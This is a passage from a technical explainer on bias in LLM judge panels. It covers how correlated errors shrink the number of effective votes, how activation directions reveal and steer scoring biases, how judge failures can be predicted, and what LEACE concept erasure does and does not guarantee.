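independent judges. With k = 9 and ρ = 0.391, that is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli also tried more elaborate ways of combining the votes, but those that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting on any of the four datasets. A method that weights judges by how their errors correlate closed about 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

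Some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous items on which people also disagree. But on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes.

Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than pairs from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They compared panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench:

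| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three-company panel behind the Artificial Analysis ranking may therefore share many errors too.

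The correlation of 0.56 may overstate how much the frontier judges' errors overlap, because a wrong reference label makes every judge that answers correctly appear wrong. Suppose judges make independent mistakes on 4% of pairs and another 4% of the labels are wrong. Each judge then appears about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation for their main panel of ten open-weight judges. But those judges make far more mistakes of their own, so the test shows little about the frontier judges.

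A panel with more effective votes can be less accurate. The mixed panel has almost three times as many effective votes as the three frontier judges, but its majority vote was right on about seven fewer pairs out of 400.

### When the correlation is misleading

A low error correlation doesn't rule out a shared bias. Correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together around their averages, so it is unaffected by a shift that is the same for every answer. Suppose the judges' individual errors again have a standard deviation of 0.6, and all the judges add 0.6 points for bullet points. If half the answers have bullets, the bias varies between answers and produces an error correlation of 0.2. If all the answers have bullets, the correlation is zero and the formula treats ten judges as ten independent votes, although scores are still 0.6 points too high on average.

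The correlation can also fall as a panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues reversed some of the reference labels in a set of 2,000 pairs, chosen so that a group of judges with a strong position bias would be wrong together. As they raised the share of reversed labels to 20%, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Among the pairs with at least 75% agreement, 89.7% of decisions were correct with 5% of labels reversed, and 79.1% with 20% reversed. The experiment was artificial, so it shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

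Measuring error correlation also requires correct labels, because two judges can agree because both are right. Without labels, a developer can use the judges' disagreements to find pairs that people should check. But a shared bias is most likely to affect pairs on which the judges agree, so people also need to check a random sample of those.

### Bias directions in a judge's activations

Examining activations can reveal what influences a judge's scores even when other judges share its bias. Xu and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt, just before the judge gives its score. At each of the model's 32 layers, the activations h are a list of 4,096 numbers. Subtracting the list for an original input from the list for its perturbed version gives a displacement.

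The researchers estimated a bias direction using only pairs in which the score moved at least two points the expected way. They calculated the direction in six ways. Three summarise the displacements by their mean, their geometric median (which is less sensitive to outliers) or the main axis along which they vary. The other three find a flat boundary between the activations of clean inputs and those of biased inputs that lie unusually far from them, and use the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

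The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Estimates from the same group of three had cosines of at least 0.91. Estimates from different groups had cosines of 0.55 to 0.65, far above the near-zero values expected for random directions in such a large space. But a cosine of 0.6 is an angle of about 53 degrees, so the two groups gave only partly similar estimates of the bias direction.

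One direction also doesn't fully describe a bias. For the five bias types the researchers examined at layer 25, the main direction explained 39% to 47% of the variation in the displacements, the top three explained 71% to 79%, and the top five explained 84% to 89%. These figures are the basis for the claim that each bias type occupies a space of three to five dimensions, though the exact number depends on how much variation is left out.

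These estimates need no human labels for merit, but someone must first create the perturbed inputs. The method can therefore describe a bias that no one has named, such as the effect of an automated rewrite, as long as there are examples of it.

### Steering in both directions

To test whether these directions affect scores, Xu and colleagues changed the activations at one layer to

h + αv,

where v is the bias direction, with length 1, and α is the strength of the change. They then let the remaining layers run as usual. A positive α imitates the bias, and a negative α counteracts it.

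For each bias, they chose the α that gave the largest effect while keeping at least 93% of the outputs valid and limiting changes to the ranking of the answers. They repeated the test with vectors of the same length in random directions and in the directions of other bias types. The table gives the shift in scores as the Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions. When all scores move in the same direction, this is the average number of points they move.

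| Bias that lowers scores | Its own direction | Directions of the other three types, on average | Random directions, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable authority cue | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Most reviewers disliked the answer | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author belongs to a disliked group | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Answer is unreviewed AI output | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Xu and colleagues describe the effect of random directions as an order of magnitude smaller. In the detailed results, which cover two more biases, a bias's own direction had about 6 to 11 times the effect of a random one. This is strong evidence that the effect depends on the direction of the change, not just its size.

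Subtracting the direction removed 52% to 62% of the gap between the biased and original score distributions on inputs whose scores a bias had lowered by at least two points. On pairs the researchers hadn't used to estimate the directions, it removed 45% to 54%. About half the gap remained, though they describe the result as near-baseline scoring. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer neutrally removed only 9% to 15%.

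A developer using this correction must also know which inputs need it. Subtracting the direction when no bias is present could raise a score that was already right.

### How much bias types overlap

The study's best evidence about unknown biases comes from swapping directions between bias types. The direction for another bias type had 2.2 to 2.5 times less effect than the right one, but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one. The bias types therefore partly overlap. A correction for known biases might also reduce an unknown one, though probably by much less.

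The row for authority cues is weaker evidence than the other three because its largest effect came from a different estimation method than the one the researchers give for the swap test. The two figures may therefore not be comparable.

The overlap may also be specific to these four types. All four lower scores, and their perturbations all attach an unfavourable note about the answer or its author. The judge may represent them similarly because there is a note or because the note is negative. A preference for triple spaces involves no note and raises the score, so its direction could overlap much less with theirs. A real mistake also lowers an answer's score, and the swap test doesn't show whether mistakes move the activations in a similar direction. If they do, removing the common part would make the judge less sensitive to them.

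### Predicting failures on new benchmarks

Xu and colleagues also used activations to predict when a judge would fail, meaning that an unfavourable perturbation would lower the score by at least one point. Their simplest predictor measures how far an input's activations extend along the bias directions at each layer and combines these measurements using logistic regression. They trained it on six benchmarks and tested it on three others, which cover social reasoning, social stereotypes and difficult science questions.

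On these new benchmarks, the predictor reached an AUC of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. With other choices of the three held-out benchmarks, the AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.83. A more complex predictor scored higher on the familiar benchmarks (0.90 against 0.87) but lower on the new ones (0.75 against 0.82).

GPT-4o mini, used as a detector that read only the text, had an AUC of about 0.63. This comparison favours the activation method, because the researchers trained the activation predictor on examples of failure but gave GPT-4o mini only instructions. A text classifier trained on the same examples would show how much of the advantage comes from the activations.

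This test used new benchmarks but no new bias types. The appendices contain no test that leaves out a whole bias type. That would require estimating the directions and training the predictor on six of the seven types, testing it on the seventh, and repeating this for each type. Without such a test, the 0.82 shows that the predictor works on new subjects, but not that it can warn of an unknown bias.

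One of the researchers' simpler measures is more promising for that purpose, because it doesn't use the bias directions. The Mahalanobis distance,

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

measures how unusual an input's activations are, given the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the clean inputs. A predictor that used only this distance reached an AUC of 0.71 on a test set with both familiar and new benchmarks. That is better than the text detector's 0.63, although the researchers again trained and tested the predictor on the same bias types.

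This measure could flag an unknown bias that produces unusual activations, but it would probably miss one that depends on ordinary features, such as length. Clean answers vary in length too, so a long answer that benefits from a length bias may produce normal activations.

### What LEACE guarantees

Linear concept erasure removes information about a feature from the activations and comes with a mathematical guarantee. The standard method is *LEACE* (2023). The developer first collects activations for inputs with and without a feature, such as a fake citation, and marks them with a label z of 1 or 0. Once LEACE has learned the correction from these examples, it can apply it to new inputs without labels. In the notation of *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), the correction is

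r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ).

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean, rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, and uses P to pick out the part linearly related to the feature. It then converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the activations. If some directions have no variance, a generalised inverse replaces Σ^(−1/2). For a yes-or-no feature, P picks out at most one direction.

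The formula is simpler if the activations already have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Let u be the direction, with length 1, from the average activations without the feature to the average with it. The correction is then

r(h) = h − u(u·h).

The covariance between h and z is a multiple of u, say cu, so after the correction it is cu − u(u·cu) = 0. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that under these conditions steering to erase a concept is a special case of LEACE.

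LEACE guarantees that

Cov(r(h), z) = 0,

so the average activations are the same with and without the feature. No linear predictor of z can then have a lower expected loss than always giving the same answer, for the usual convex measures of loss. Among all corrections that multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE achieves this with the smallest average squared change. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes the method in the same terms, as zero covariance with the least distortion.

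The guarantee holds exactly for the distribution whose mean and covariances the formula uses. If these are estimated from a finite sample, it holds exactly on that sample but only approximately on new answers from the same source. If a model learns to use the feature in a new way, the covariance can become non-zero again.

### What erasure leaves behind

Activations can contain information about a feature even when their averages are the same with and without it. Suppose one activation is always 0 without a fake citation, and is −1 or +1 equally often with one. The average is zero in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing, but the absolute value is always 0 without a fake citation and 1 with one. The judge's later layers are not linear, so they could use this difference.

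*Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that even a linear score can still give information about the order of two inputs. Suppose the activation is 0 without the citation, and with it is −1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. The average is 0 in both cases, but if we guess that the answer with the lower activation has the citation, we are right 75% of the time.

If answers with citations really are better on average, equalising the average activations also erases some of the information about merit. Using original and perturbed versions of the same answers avoids this problem, provided the perturbation leaves merit unchanged. The SPLINCE method erases a feature while preserving the activations' covariance with a second label, such as merit, but the developer then needs merit labels.

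The guarantee covers only the feature that the developer labelled. Suppose an unknown bias moves the activations in a direction that has a cosine of c with the erased subspace (the set of directions that the correction removes). After erasure, the share of its length that remains is

√(1 − c²).

| Cosine with the erased subspace | Length that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% |
| 0.4 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
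| 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 31% |

With a cosine of 0.4, 92% of the bias's length remains. For LEACE, these figures apply to the rescaled activations. They don't determine how much of the bias's effect on the score remains, because that depends on how the later layers use each direction. The whole effect would disappear if the score depended only on the erased direction, and would remain if the score didn't depend on that direction at all.

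Erasing more directions helps only if the unknown bias overlaps with them. Erasing five directions for each of Xu and colleagues' seven bias types would remove at most 35 of 4,096 dimensions, so a bias in a random direction would typically keep more than 99% of its length. The bias types partly overlap, however, which suggests that some unknown biases would shrink more. Xu and colleagues mention erasure as an alternative to steering but didn't test it on a judge, so it isn't known how much it would reduce bias or the judge's accuracy.
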